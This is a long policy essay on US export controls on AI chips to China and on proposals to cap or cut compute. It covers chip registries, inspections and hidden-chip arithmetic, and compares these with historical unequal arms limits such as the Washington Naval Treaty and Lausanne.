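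Chinese scholars quoted in the state press also describe the dispute in terms of interests. In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), Zhou Mi of a trade policy research academy said that China's own export controls mainly serve its development goals and national security, and presented the latest suspension as a sign of goodwill. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University blamed the American rule on domestic pressure and rivalry between departments. If Chinese officials share Chen's view, they would expect American policy to remain unpredictable whatever China does. But the newspaper chooses whom to quote, so these comments are better evidence of the government's message than of private opinion.

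Beijing is hurting its own companies by keeping out chips they want. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company, quoted by Anthropic, called the likely effect of American chips "huge, really huge". Resentment in the strict sense requires accepting a loss, but people also accept losses to protect themselves against future risks. China's refusal has so far been selective, and it protects an industry that Beijing was already trying to build.

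### The argument for tighter controls

Anthropic argues that the controls have worked and that their main weakness is poor enforcement. China spent heavily on chips for years before 2022 and still depends on foreign technology. In Anthropic's view, better algorithms cannot make up for the shortage because researchers need compute to find them. As AI models do more of this research, the side with more compute should pull further ahead.

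According to this account, closing the remaining routes would let the United States secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Anthropic expects a larger lead to give American companies more time to test their models for safety and to make China more willing to negotiate. Dodge and Hochberg, who oppose an AI treaty with China, also favour strict controls.

Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would gain commercially from tighter controls. Its explanation is also hard to test while the gaps in enforcement remain, because Anthropic can credit the controls if Chinese models fall behind and blame smuggling, rentals and distillation if they keep up. The 2026 rule could provide a better test. If rented chips did much to help Chinese developers keep up, their lag should grow once they lose access, unless they find more chips elsewhere or rely more on distillation.

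The expectation that China would negotiate more readily if it were behind in AI is more doubtful. A long American lead would give China a reason to negotiate, but it would do nothing to solve the commitment problem.

### The argument that controls backfire

Critics reply that refusing to sell a technology creates competitors. CEPA's *H200 a perspective on export control failures* points out that when the United States refused to sell drones abroad, Turkey, Israel and China developed their own and took much of the market. Satellite makers in other countries advertised products as free of American export restrictions. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a similar argument about AI chips, saying that every sale Nvidia lost in China would give Huawei money and experience.

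The drone comparison is a poor guide to how fast this might happen with chips, because several countries could already build drones. Beijing's response to the H200 also weakens the case for selling China more chips. If China protects Huawei's market even when American chips are available, loosening the controls will do less to keep China dependent on them than Huang hoped. It could still preserve some dependence, since Chinese companies keep looking for ways to buy from Nvidia. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card, worth over $35 billion at list price.

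The Brookings commentary, from February 2026, argues that the value of the controls depends on how close superintelligence is. If a short delay could give the United States a decisive and permanent advantage, strict controls might be justified. But the commentary argues that AI progress had slowed to modest improvements, so Washington was giving up the world's largest chip market for little benefit. Events since then have undermined that premise. In April, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, and Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers used the model to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. By the commentary's reasoning, faster progress strengthens the case for controls.

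*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay in the Cairo Review, argues that once the American and Chinese governments both believe the first to build human-level AI will dominate the other, either may consider attacking the other's data centres. China might also move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips that American companies depend on. These dangers would be more serious if AI progress were fast. Fearon and Powell describe this fear of a coming shift in power, and controls could intensify it by making China expect to lose. The essay offers no evidence that Chinese leaders are considering such an attack, and its author thinks they have probably not worked through the implications.

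The essay also claims that American policy has blocked international progress on AI safety and will continue to do so, because no global rules can work without China. This claim now looks too strong. American and Chinese officials planned their first AI safety dialogue for around the time of the November 2026 summit in Shenzhen, and Trump and Xi met there as planned, days after the rule on overseas computing. The two governments have been able to talk about safety while fighting over chips, but they have not yet agreed on any limit that would require either to trust the other.

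## What would a demand to give up AI computing capacity involve?

To give up computing capacity, China would have to declare its chips, surrender or destroy some of them, limit production of new ones and admit foreign inspectors for as long as the limits lasted. Three prominent proposals include some of these measures, but none is directed at China alone. Two would bind the United States to the same rules, and the third relies on threats that either country could make. The deeper the cuts, the more it would matter if China had hidden some chips.

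### Who would give up what

*AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) is the least coercive of the three. It is a scenario describing what the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks governments should do. The United States and China keep their AI chips, but they take joint control of the supply of new ones, locate the existing ones and put nearly all of them in data centres that each side can audit. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains that companies could keep training better models up to a ceiling, which both countries would raise at the same rate. The aim is to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, until about 2040. If the deal failed, the two countries would destroy the computing capacity built under it, for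 example with kill switches that each held over the other's chips.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. Their draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Owners could keep their chips and still run existing models, but only under monitoring. The United States and China would govern the treaty together, each with a veto. States that refused to join could not buy AI chips from members, and members could use force against any state that tried to build superintelligence.

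The central idea of *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", which is modelled on nuclear deterrence. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt, with anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. A government that expected this would have less reason to try. The strategy needs no treaty, and no state would have to give up its chips. It also calls for tracking chips to keep them away from terrorists and other dangerous groups.

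| Proposal | What the United States gives up | What China gives up | What backs the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Its lead, and sole control of its data centres | Sole control of its data centres | Mutual audits, and destruction of new compute if the deal fails |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Its lead, and large training runs | Large training runs | Inspections, sanctions and, as a last resort, force |
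| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Any attempt to dominate through AI | Any attempt to dominate through AI | Threats of sabotage |
| One-sided removal | Nothing | Most of its chips | American threats |

One-sided removal would be harsher than any of the three, since China would lose machines while the United States kept its own. MIRI's draft comes closest to it in its rules for states that violate the agreement or leave it. The governing council could order a violator to hand over hardware. A withdrawing state would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, either permanently disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking machines or send them abroad. But China could veto an order to hand over its own hardware, and the withdrawal rule would apply equally to the United States.

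### Counting the chips

A state cannot prove that it has given up most of its chips unless others know how many it had. Under MIRI's draft, every member would have 120 days to register each cluster (a connected group of chips) with more computing power than 16 H100s. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where possible, and members would update it at least every 90 days.

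Sixteen H100s cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Scher and colleagues chose the threshold partly because a cluster of that size would need about two years to reach the treaty's limit on training. Larger clusters would reach it much sooner, so the inspectors would start with those:

| Size of cluster, in H100-equivalents | Time needed to reach the banned level of training | When inspectors should have registered clusters of this size |
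|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

This timetable, from an appendix, conflicts with the treaty text, which allows 120 days for clusters of every size. The difference may not matter much at first, because most AI chips are in a small number of very large data centres. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that smaller clusters would be harder to find.

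The inspectors who disarmed Germany in the 1920s had no reliable starting figure for its weapons. Chip inspectors would have better records, because a handful of companies make nearly all AI chips and know who bought them. Records for China are much poorer because many of its chips were smuggled in. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled chips is roughly a third of China's total compute, which implies a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The smuggling estimate could be off by hundreds of thousands, so an outsider could not tell an accurate Chinese declaration from one that left out 30,000 chips, or 1.5 percent of the total.

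Chips smuggled past American export controls may be running in ordinary commercial data centres, where Chinese officials could find and declare them. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments, working together, could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. That would require China's active help, which a government under threat has less reason to give. Even if China did help, it might struggle to convince others that it had found every chip. Iraq had this problem in 2003, when it truthfully denied having a nuclear programme.

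### Moving or destroying chips

MIRI's draft would leave the largest data centres where they are and put inspectors in them. Owners of smaller clusters would move their chips to monitored sites and use them remotely, as customers of cloud companies already do. Governments could buy the chips or offer cheap electricity to owners who cooperated. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, because somebody might repair them.

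A demand for removal would go much further. If China had to give up 90 percent of its roughly 2 million H100-equivalents, it would lose 1.8 million, worth about 56 billion dollars at the 2025 price of an H100. That figure excludes the buildings and power equipment, which would lose much of their value without the chips.

The United States could demand the chips for itself, as the Soviet Union took machines from Manchuria, but it would gain little. It already has about seven times China's compute, so taking China's chips would add only about 13 percent to its stock. At the recent pace, that stock would grow by as much in less than two months anyway. The purpose of taking the chips would therefore be to weaken China. Destroying them would do that just as well and would be easier to verify, since nobody would have to track them afterwards. But China could not get them back if the United States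 later broke its side of the agreement.

Scher and colleagues considered a world without AI chips and decided against proposing one. They estimate that if governments dismantled both the chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild enough capacity for superintelligence, so others would have plenty of time to intervene. But the world would also lose every useful service that runs on those chips. They think monitoring can work well enough to avoid that loss, although they admit they may not have found the best balance.

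### Controlling new production

China could replace lost chips if it could still make or buy them, so the demand would also have to cover factories. MIRI's draft would put monitors in the plants that make processors and high-speed memory and in those that package and assemble the finished chips. A plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The council could also cap the world's yearly chip production so that no country could build up a large stock and then leave the agreement.

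The draft is stricter about chipmaking machines than about chips. Members could normally sell each other chips, but each sale of a machine would require American and Chinese consent. AI chips typically last only a few years, whereas a factory can keep making new ones for much longer. Scher and colleagues worry that a state might join the treaty, build a chip industry with foreign equipment and then withdraw.

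Alexander thinks controlling new chips is the easy part of Plan A, since the few companies that design or make them are in the United States, China or countries that depend heavily on one of the two. Each government would tell its companies to sell only to licensed customers and would let the other side's auditors check that they comply. This is easy only if both governments want it. If the United States imposed a production limit on China alone, American auditors would have to work inside Huawei and its manufacturers, the companies Beijing has tried hardest to protect.

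A ban on AI chips would leave much of the capacity to make them. Some factories use the same processes for AI chips and phone chips, so a Chinese factory could keep its engineers and most of its machines working on products that the ban allowed. Scher and colleagues expect monitoring to have little effect on ordinary chips, because AI chips have distinctive features, such as large amounts of high-speed memory. Closing the factories would remove more capacity than a ban, but it would also deprive makers of phones and other electronics of parts.

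### Inspecting machines and researchers

Once the chips were in known places, inspectors would have to check what the chips were being used for. MIRI's draft lists cameras, measurements of power use and rerunning work that operators say they have done. Inspectors could also insist on slow connections between chips, which would still allow operators to run existing models but make training a new one impractical. If the inspectors could not tell what a data centre was being used for, its operators would have to switch the chips off.

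Some of the technology does not exist yet. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop on-chip controls that a capable government could not easily defeat. Alexander says the monitoring equipment for Plan A would take one or two years. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site, possibly in data centres that also do military work. The draft treaty allows less intrusive inspections at sensitive sites, but Scher and colleagues concede that it could lose support if countries thought the different treatment unfair.

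Members could also ask to inspect a suspicious site, up to 20 times a year in each country, and the host would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. But the council would have to approve each visit by consensus, so either China or the United States could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence agencies, as Britain and France did in Germany after 1927.

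Scher and colleagues cite research showing that better methods reduce the computing needed to train a model of a given ability to about a third each year. With that rate of improvement, a limit on chips becomes looser every year. Suppose the United States allowed China to keep 200,000 H100-equivalents and wanted to hold its AI capability constant:

allowance after three years = 200,000 ÷ 3³ = about 7,400

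The United States would have to demand further cuts every year even if China complied fully. MIRI's draft tries to avoid this by also banning research on better training methods and more efficient AI chips. Officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. They compare it to an international centre founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. But a ban on research in China alone would not stop progress elsewhere, and Chinese researchers could learn from published foreign work.

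### Hidden chips after a freeze and after a deep cut

Suppose China has 2 million H100-equivalents and declares 98.5 percent of them. The remaining 1.5 percent, or 30,000, stay hidden. Under a freeze, which lets China keep everything it has declared, the hidden chips add very little:

30,000 ÷ 1,970,000 = 1.5%

Now suppose China has to give up 90 percent of its declared chips. It keeps 197,000, and the hidden stock is the same size as before:

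30,000 ÷ 197,000 = 15%

The next table repeats the calculation for other cases, with the hidden chips as a percentage of the declared chips China still has:

| Share of chips hidden at the start | Freeze | 50% cut | 90% cut | 99% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 50% |
| 1.5% | 1.5% | 3% | 15% | 152% |
| 5% | 5% | 11% | 53% | 526% |

A small error in counting China's computing power would matter little under a freeze but could decide whether a deep cut had worked. If China had hidden just 1.5 percent of its computing power at the start, it would have more in secret than in the open after a 99 percent cut. Inspectors would therefore have to be far more accurate to make a deep cut as reliable as a shallow one.

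Whether the United States should worry about hidden Chinese chips depends partly on how many chips it keeps. If only China made cuts, its 30,000 hidden chips would equal about 0.2 percent of the American stock of roughly 14 million. The figure would be about 2 percent if both countries cut their stocks by 90 percent, and 15 percent if they cut to equal levels of 197,000. Hidden chips would therefore add little to China's relative power if only China made cuts, but could most easily upset the balance under a seemingly fair agreement that reduced both countries to the same low level.

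Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Under their assumptions about efficiency, 30,000 H100-equivalents could reach the draft's limit on training in about nine hours and finish a run a hundred times larger in 39 days. If a model of that size could cause a catastrophe, it would not matter that the United States had far more chips. They therefore also want to locate existing chips, not only track new ones, even though new chips will soon make up most of the world's supply.

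The AI Futures Project is less worried, because Plan A lets the legal stock of chips grow. Alexander reports its estimate that a secret project with 1.5 percent of a country's compute would need more than a decade to build superintelligent AI and gain a decisive advantage. In one branch of the scenario, a secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25 percent of the world's roughly 200 million. The estimate depends on slow progress in training methods as well as on scarce hardware. If methods improved threefold each year and the secret project could use them, after three years 30,000 hidden chips could do as much as 810,000 could at the start.

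### What might lead China to defy the terms

A 90 percent cut would do far more damage to civilian life than most arms limits. The chips that train new models also run the existing ones, so Chinese companies would have to withdraw or ration services that people already use. They could try to rent computing power abroad, but American rules now restrict that too. The public would notice the loss, and would know that the United States had imposed it while keeping its own machines. Theories of humiliation and status predict resentment under these conditions. Plan A and MIRI's draft would both avoid such a visible inequality, since Chinese users would keep their present services and Americans would live under the same limits.

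If China refused, insecurity seems a more likely motive than resentment, as it does for China's refusal of Nvidia chips. AI systems already find software flaws that attackers could use, and a country with few chips would have trouble keeping up in both attack and defence. The commitment problem would therefore give China a reason to refuse at the start. This problem would be worse because the limit would have to fall as training methods improved, so the United States could not honestly promise that its first demand would be its last.

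The inventory would weaken China, because a list of its large data centres would show an attacker what to target. Scher and colleagues say one advantage of gathering chips together is that others could disable them more easily. Iran has resisted showing inspectors its uranium while under threat of American attack, and China could object to revealing its chips on the same grounds. Under Plan A or MIRI's draft, American data centres would be equally exposed, so each government would have something to lose by attacking first. If only China had to give up its chips, it would lack that protection and would have to rely on its nuclear weapons and its control of rare earths to deter an attack.

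How soon China would benefit from cheating depends on whether it broke the terms secretly or openly. A secret project would have to work slowly with whatever chips it had. In an open breakout, China would expel the inspectors and use all its remaining chips. If it still had 197,000, it could reach the draft's training limit in less than an hour and a half, and finish a run a hundred times larger in about six days. Other governments would have very little time to respond, though one large training run would not necessarily give China a decisive advantage.

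Removing more chips slows an open breakout, because China would have to rebuild or reimport what it lost. It also makes the hidden stock more important, as the table shows. No depth of cut would make both risks small unless the inspectors were very accurate.

### Would the plans hold?

An agreement that lets computing capacity grow could leave the world in more danger if it later failed. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* uses "tinder" to mean what countries could suddenly use to race towards superintelligence once Plan A's restrictions had gone. It argues that this race would be much faster and more dangerous than one that started without an agreement. How much danger a failed agreement would add depends on how dangerous AI would have been anyway. If human extinction was already 99 percent likely, a faster race could hardly make things worse. If the risk was 10 percent, and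 a shortage of computing power would have kept progress gradual, a failed agreement could increase the risk dramatically.

According to Forethought, the solution is "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", which the AI Futures Project had already included in its plan. Destroying the chips built under the agreement would leave both countries with roughly the hardware they started with. But this would have to work just when the two governments had stopped cooperating. If each expected the deal to collapse, each would want to disable the other's chips before losing its own. A country with a kill switch could also use it to threaten the other in unrelated disputes, such as one over Taiwan. Even after the chips were destroyed, researchers would keep what they had learned while the agreement lasted.

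Alexander regards the collapse of the deal as the biggest risk of moving too slowly. He notes that the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted for decades before Russia's war in Ukraine led to the suspension of the last one in 2023. That treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted only about two years. He thinks an AI agreement would probably collapse if it had to last fifty years, so governments should get what they want from it within a decade or two. The treaty limits on Russia and Germany each lasted about fifteen years. They mainly bound the losing side, so they are only a rough guide to a mutual agreement, but they suggest that Plan A's timetable is ambitious rather than absurd.

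Both governments would also have to accept the terms. Alexander expects China to be interested because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. By the same reasoning, the United States has a motive to refuse. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the costs of their treaty, and say that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to it. They argue that racing is riskier, since even a 10 percent chance of extinction is too high. This will persuade only people who think the risk is roughly that large, and experts disagree widely about it.

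Dodge and Hochberg's objection, that China would cheat while American institutions made the United States comply, applies to both plans. The plans' supporters reply that they have designed the agreements for parties that do not trust each other. Alexander says that Plan A should benefit each side even if the other tries as hard as it can to cheat. This reply depends on how complete the inventory of chips is. If the two countries could find 98.5 percent of the chips, the worst cheating might take more than a decade to succeed. The United States would have no such assurance if Epoch AI's uncertainty about smuggling persisted after inspectors arrived.

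The threat of sabotage does not require China's consent, but it creates other difficulties. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which follows an attack that everyone can see, sabotage would have to come before a rival finished building superintelligence. Governments would therefore have to judge from outside how close a project was and whether it was meant for domination or for ordinary commercial use. Hendrycks and colleagues present sabotage as fairly easy, and large data centres are hard to conceal, but an attack could start a war between nuclear powers. It might also prompt a larger and more secret programme, as the raid on Osirak did.

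MIRI's draft treaty sets rules meant to make the use of force less dangerous. A state could attack only on credible evidence and in proportion to the threat, and normally only after trying sanctions. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop, and it could not seize territory or overthrow the target's government. Members would promise not to retaliate against an attack that followed these rules. A state outside the treaty would not have made that promise, and China would have little reason to trust the limits if it had not helped to write them.

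## Which terms make an unequal limit last?

An unequal limit allows one state less of something than it allows another. Such limits have tended to last when the weaker state kept enough strength to defend itself and would have lost something valuable by leaving. Terms that achieve this, such as cuts on both sides, continuing payments and security assurances, require the stronger state to give up money, secrecy or freedom of action.

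### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning more battleships than they could comfortably afford. By 1921 Japan was spending about a third of its national budget on its navy. In February 1922 the three countries, along with France and Italy, agreed in Washington to stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years, with a few exceptions, and to scrap many of those they had. The treaty allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000 tons, or 60 percent as much.

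Japanese naval planners had wanted 70 percent. They assumed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific would need to be about one and a half times as large as the defending fleet:

American fleet if Japan had 70 percent = 100 ÷ 70 = 1.43 times Japan's

American fleet if Japan had 60 percent = 100 ÷ 60 = 1.67 times Japan's

By this rule, ten percentage points decided whether Japan could defend itself.

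Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, accepted 60 percent anyway because he expected Japan to do even worse in an unlimited race with the United States, whose economy was much larger. He also won a freeze on new fortifications in much of the western Pacific, including the American bases in the Philippines and Guam. The American fleet would have struggled to fight near Japan without strong bases there, so the freeze partly offset the difference in tonnage. American codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions to its delegation, so the American negotiators knew that Japan would settle for 60 percent.

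The treaty lost its most powerful Japanese defender when Katō died in 1923. A group of officers known as the fleet faction treated the ratio as an insult and a danger. When the government accepted further limits in 1930 against the advice of the naval general staff, the faction's supporters claimed that it had violated the emperor's constitutional right to command the armed forces. In 1933 and 1934 the navy minister forced out many senior officers who had supported the treaties.

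The United States had also left much of its allowance unused, so Japan's actual naval strength was more than 60 percent of America's. In March 1934 Congress authorised enough ships to bring the navy up to the treaty limits, which gave Japanese admirals a reason to fear the next few years. The treaty let any member leave at the end of 1936 if it gave two years' notice, and Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934.

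Resentment, insecurity and opportunity therefore all gave Japan reason to leave the naval treaty. But leaving turned out badly, as Katō had predicted. In 1940 Congress passed a single law to expand the American navy by about 70 percent, and Japan could not keep up. Some Japanese officers had foreseen this, which suggests that resentment made others underrate the value of the treaty's limits on the American navy.

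### Sèvres and Lausanne

The Treaty of Sèvres, which the Allies imposed on the Ottoman Empire in August 1920, was much harsher. It limited the empire's forces to about 50,000 men and put its budget under a British, French and Italian commission. Greece received eastern Thrace and the administration of Smyrna (now İzmir), and the treaty provided for an independent Armenia and possibly a Kurdish state. The sultan's government signed, but no Ottoman parliament ratified the treaty.

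Turkish nationalists under Mustafa Kemal had already set up a rival government in Ankara. They defeated Armenia in 1920, reached a settlement with France in 1921 and drove the Greek army out of Anatolia in September 1922. The Allies were too tired and divided to fight another large war over the treaty, so they negotiated a new one.

Under the Treaty of Lausanne of July 1923, Turkey kept Anatolia and eastern Thrace and gave up its claims to the Arab provinces. The Allies dropped the limit on the army, the financial commission and the legal privileges that foreigners had held in the empire. Some unequal terms remained. Turkey had to keep troops away from the Straits, the waterway between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean, and could not freely raise its tariffs for five years. The settlement lasted, but it was not necessarily humane, since Greece and Turkey also agreed to a compulsory exchange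 of well over a million people.

Turkey later got the other signatories' consent to end the ban on fortifying the Straits. In April 1936, a month after German troops entered the Rhineland, it asked them for a new agreement. They met at Montreux that summer and let Turkey fortify the Straits again. Turkey had security reasons to want this, but it did not have to break the treaty to get it.

Turkey negotiated Lausanne just after winning a war, so the terms roughly matched what each side could expect from more fighting. Werner and Yuen's theory predicts that such a settlement will last, so negotiation alone may not explain why Lausanne did. Turkish anger alone would not have defeated the Greek army, and Sèvres failed because the Allies demanded more than they were willing to enforce.

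### The semiconductor agreement of 1986

Japan next accepted an unequal limit on an important industry as an ally of the United States. By the mid-1980s Japanese companies were selling most of the world's memory chips, and American competitors accused them of selling below cost. Under threat of American tariffs, Japan signed an agreement in September 1986 to monitor its companies' export prices and help foreign chipmakers sell more in Japan. A confidential letter mentioned an expectation that the foreign share of the Japanese market would rise from about 10 percent to more than 20 percent within five years.

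Washington took the 20 percent in the letter as a promise, but Tokyo considered it only a hope. In April 1987 President Reagan accused Japan of failing to keep the agreement and put 100 percent tariffs on about $300 million worth of Japanese electronics.

The agreement had economic effects that the American industry had not wanted. Japanese companies cut production and memory prices rose sharply, so American computer makers paid more and Japanese chipmakers earned large profits. Most American companies had already stopped making memory chips, but South Korea's Samsung was expanding and gained from the higher prices. The foreign share of the Japanese market did pass 20 percent in late 1992. Japan's share of world chip sales later fell from about half to about a tenth. Many Japanese people blame the agreement, although Korean and Taiwanese competition and Japan's long slump probably mattered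 too.

The agreement caused resentment in Japan. In *The Japan That Can Say No* (1989), a bestseller he wrote with Sony's chairman, the nationalist politician Shintaro Ishihara pointed out that American missiles needed Japanese chips and that Japan could sell the chips to the Soviet Union instead. Japan never did so. Its government refused numerical targets in later trade talks, and when a second agreement expired in 1996, the two countries replaced it with one that had no target. Japan depended on America for its defence and for much of its trade, so it waited for the agreement to end instead of breaking it. China does not depend on America for its defence.

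### Terms that reduce the incentive to defect

These cases suggest several ways to make a limit on computing power easier to keep. Each answers some explanations of defection better than others.

| Feature | Explanation it mainly answers | Cost to the stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on both sides | Resentment, and insecurity if the cuts reduce a threat | Part of its lead, and secrecy about its own facilities |
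| Compensation | Opportunity | Payments for as long as the limit lasts |
| Shared access to AI services | Opportunity | Help for a competitor's economy |
| Storage instead of destruction | Insecurity | A faster breakout |
| Gradual steps | Insecurity | A longer wait, and a concession at every step |
| Fixed review dates | Resentment and insecurity | The risk that the limit ends while it is still needed |
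| Security assurances | Insecurity | Freedom to threaten or use force |

### Limits on both sides

The Washington treaty shows that mutual limits are useful but not always enough. The United States scrapped more tonnage than Japan did, including several unfinished battleships, and Japan stayed within its battleship limit until the treaty ended. But the written ratio still marked Japan as inferior, so American sacrifices did not stop Japanese resentment. The MIRI and AI 2040 plans would apply the same rules to America and China instead of setting a ratio.

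Mutual limits also require each side to trust the equipment that checks the other. In *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose adding a "guarantee processor" to AI chips. The processor could give other governments reliable evidence of what a chip had done, or stop the chip from breaking agreed rules. The same technology could therefore be used in both American and Chinese data centres.

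Each government would worry that the other had hidden a back door in the design. Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions that the American National Security Agency secretly weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that two rival blocs could each make a guarantee processor to the same specification. Every instruction would pass through both, and the device would shut down if their outputs differed. In their example, duplication raises the extra cost of security from 5 percent to 10 percent.

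Inspectors would also watch the factories and examine perhaps one finished chip in every thousand. If someone had tampered with *n* chips, the chance of examining at least one of them would be:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance that sampling detects at least one compromised chip is 0.1 percent if there is only one, 63 percent if there are 1,000, and over 99 percent if there are 5,000. Sampling would therefore work well against a secret training project, which needs many chips, but badly against someone trying to steal a powerful model, who might need only one compromised chip.

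Aarne and Petrie reject letting one bloc alone design the guarantee processors for the other's chips, because it might use hidden flaws to restrict them in unexpected ways. This is a commitment problem, since the designing bloc could not credibly promise never to use such flaws. China has already questioned the security of Nvidia's H20, so it is unlikely to let the United States restrict chips in Chinese data centres unless it can do the same in American ones. Governments would also have to register and monitor the millions of existing chips that lack guarantee processors.

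### Payments and access

Compensation works best as a continuing payment that stops when the state cheats. In the earlier example of two states dividing a prize of 100, secretly rebuilding was worth 100 to the disarmed state. A payment of 20 in every period is also worth 20/(1 − 0.8) = 100, so the threat of losing it would just cancel the gain from cheating if inspectors noticed at once. If the state could collect two more payments before they caught it, it would lose only 64 percent of that value, and the payment would have to rise to about 31. Better inspections therefore reduce the payment needed.

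Compensation worked when Russia sold uranium to the United States. In 1993 the United States agreed to buy fuel made from 500 tons of highly enriched uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads. Russia earned about 17 billion dollars and completed the deliveries in 2013, despite serious quarrels with Washington. But Russia had far more uranium than it needed and kept thousands of warheads, so the sale hardly affected its security.

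The 1994 agreement between the United States and North Korea is closer to the case of a state giving up something it values. North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year and a promise of two power reactors. During the eight years the freeze lasted, North Korea secretly worked on enriching uranium, while the oil often arrived late and the reactors fell years behind schedule. The offer of oil and reactors probably delayed North Korea's first bomb, but it still wanted one, and each side could point to the other's failures when the agreement collapsed in 2002.

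The United States could afford to replace the hardware if it compensated China. Making up for China's lost growth and military power would be harder, because they would be worth far more than the hardware and Congress would have to keep voting money for a rival.

States can also offer a rival access to technology in return for accepting a limit. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its AI regulation. Governments would first give each chip a unique identity and register it, and would later track chips from owner to owner, audit them at random and add controls to the hardware. Belfield thinks this could work because the supply chain is concentrated. Only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making AI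 chips, whereas each dual-use good on the nuclear export control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Belfield's model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the most successful unequal limit in force. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states and forbids its other members to build a bomb. In return, it promises those members access to peaceful nuclear technology and commits the five to negotiate on disarmament. Its original term was 25 years, and in 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. North Korea is the only state that has announced its withdrawal. This record somewhat overstates the treaty's success, since many members either had American protection or never wanted a bomb, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

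Access to chips would be a weak reward for China, which has turned away most of the H200s it could buy. A licence that the supplier can withdraw would make explicit the dependence Beijing is trying to avoid. Access to AI services over the internet would be a weak reward for the same reason. It could replace much of what ordinary users lost, but the Chinese military would not run its operations on American servers.

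Belfield also proposes a joint AI project run by the United States, its allies and private companies, and leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase. A project that excludes China would do nothing to reassure it. Full membership would offer China more, as it did West Germany in the European Coal and Steel Community, but the United States would have to share control of its most valuable models. Even then, Chinese engineers could learn enough to build their own system if the project broke up.

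### Storage, gradual steps and review dates

A state that puts its chips into storage can take them out again if the other side breaks its promises. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and stored them under international monitoring. After the United States left in 2018, Iran waited about a year before it began to exceed the limits, and it still had the equipment to expand enrichment. Storage gave Iran a way to respond, which may be one reason it was willing to sign, but it did not save the agreement.

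AI chips make poorer insurance than centrifuges because they become outdated so quickly. After three years in storage, they would do little to protect China against newer American chips. But with better training methods, anyone worried about a secret superintelligence project would still consider the old chips dangerous. An agreement could replace them with new ones, but the United States would then be adding to the capacity it wanted to limit.

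Gradual steps let each side test the other before it gives up too much. The bargaining models support gradual steps only if the stronger state makes a concession at each one, as Germany did in the 1870s when it withdrew troops from France in stages as France paid its war indemnity. The order of the steps can prevent agreement. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear activities, and America would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first. Neither was willing to be vulnerable while it waited for the other to act. In an AI agreement, each country could disable a matching number of chips on the same day, which would reduce this risk at least for the chips both sides knew about.

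Fixed review dates give a state a legal way out. Japan gave two years' notice before leaving the naval treaty, which warned the other navies, while Russia had to break the Black Sea clauses to escape a limit that had no end date. A date also gives opponents something to wait for. Japan was already planning the battleship *Yamato* in secret before the naval limits expired. American critics of the 2015 agreement with Iran complained that some of its limits would expire too soon, and President Trump gave this as one reason for leaving. For AI, reviews would have to be frequent, because a limit on computing power loses its effect as training methods improve. Frequent reviews would also give the stronger side regular chances to demand more.

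### Security assurances

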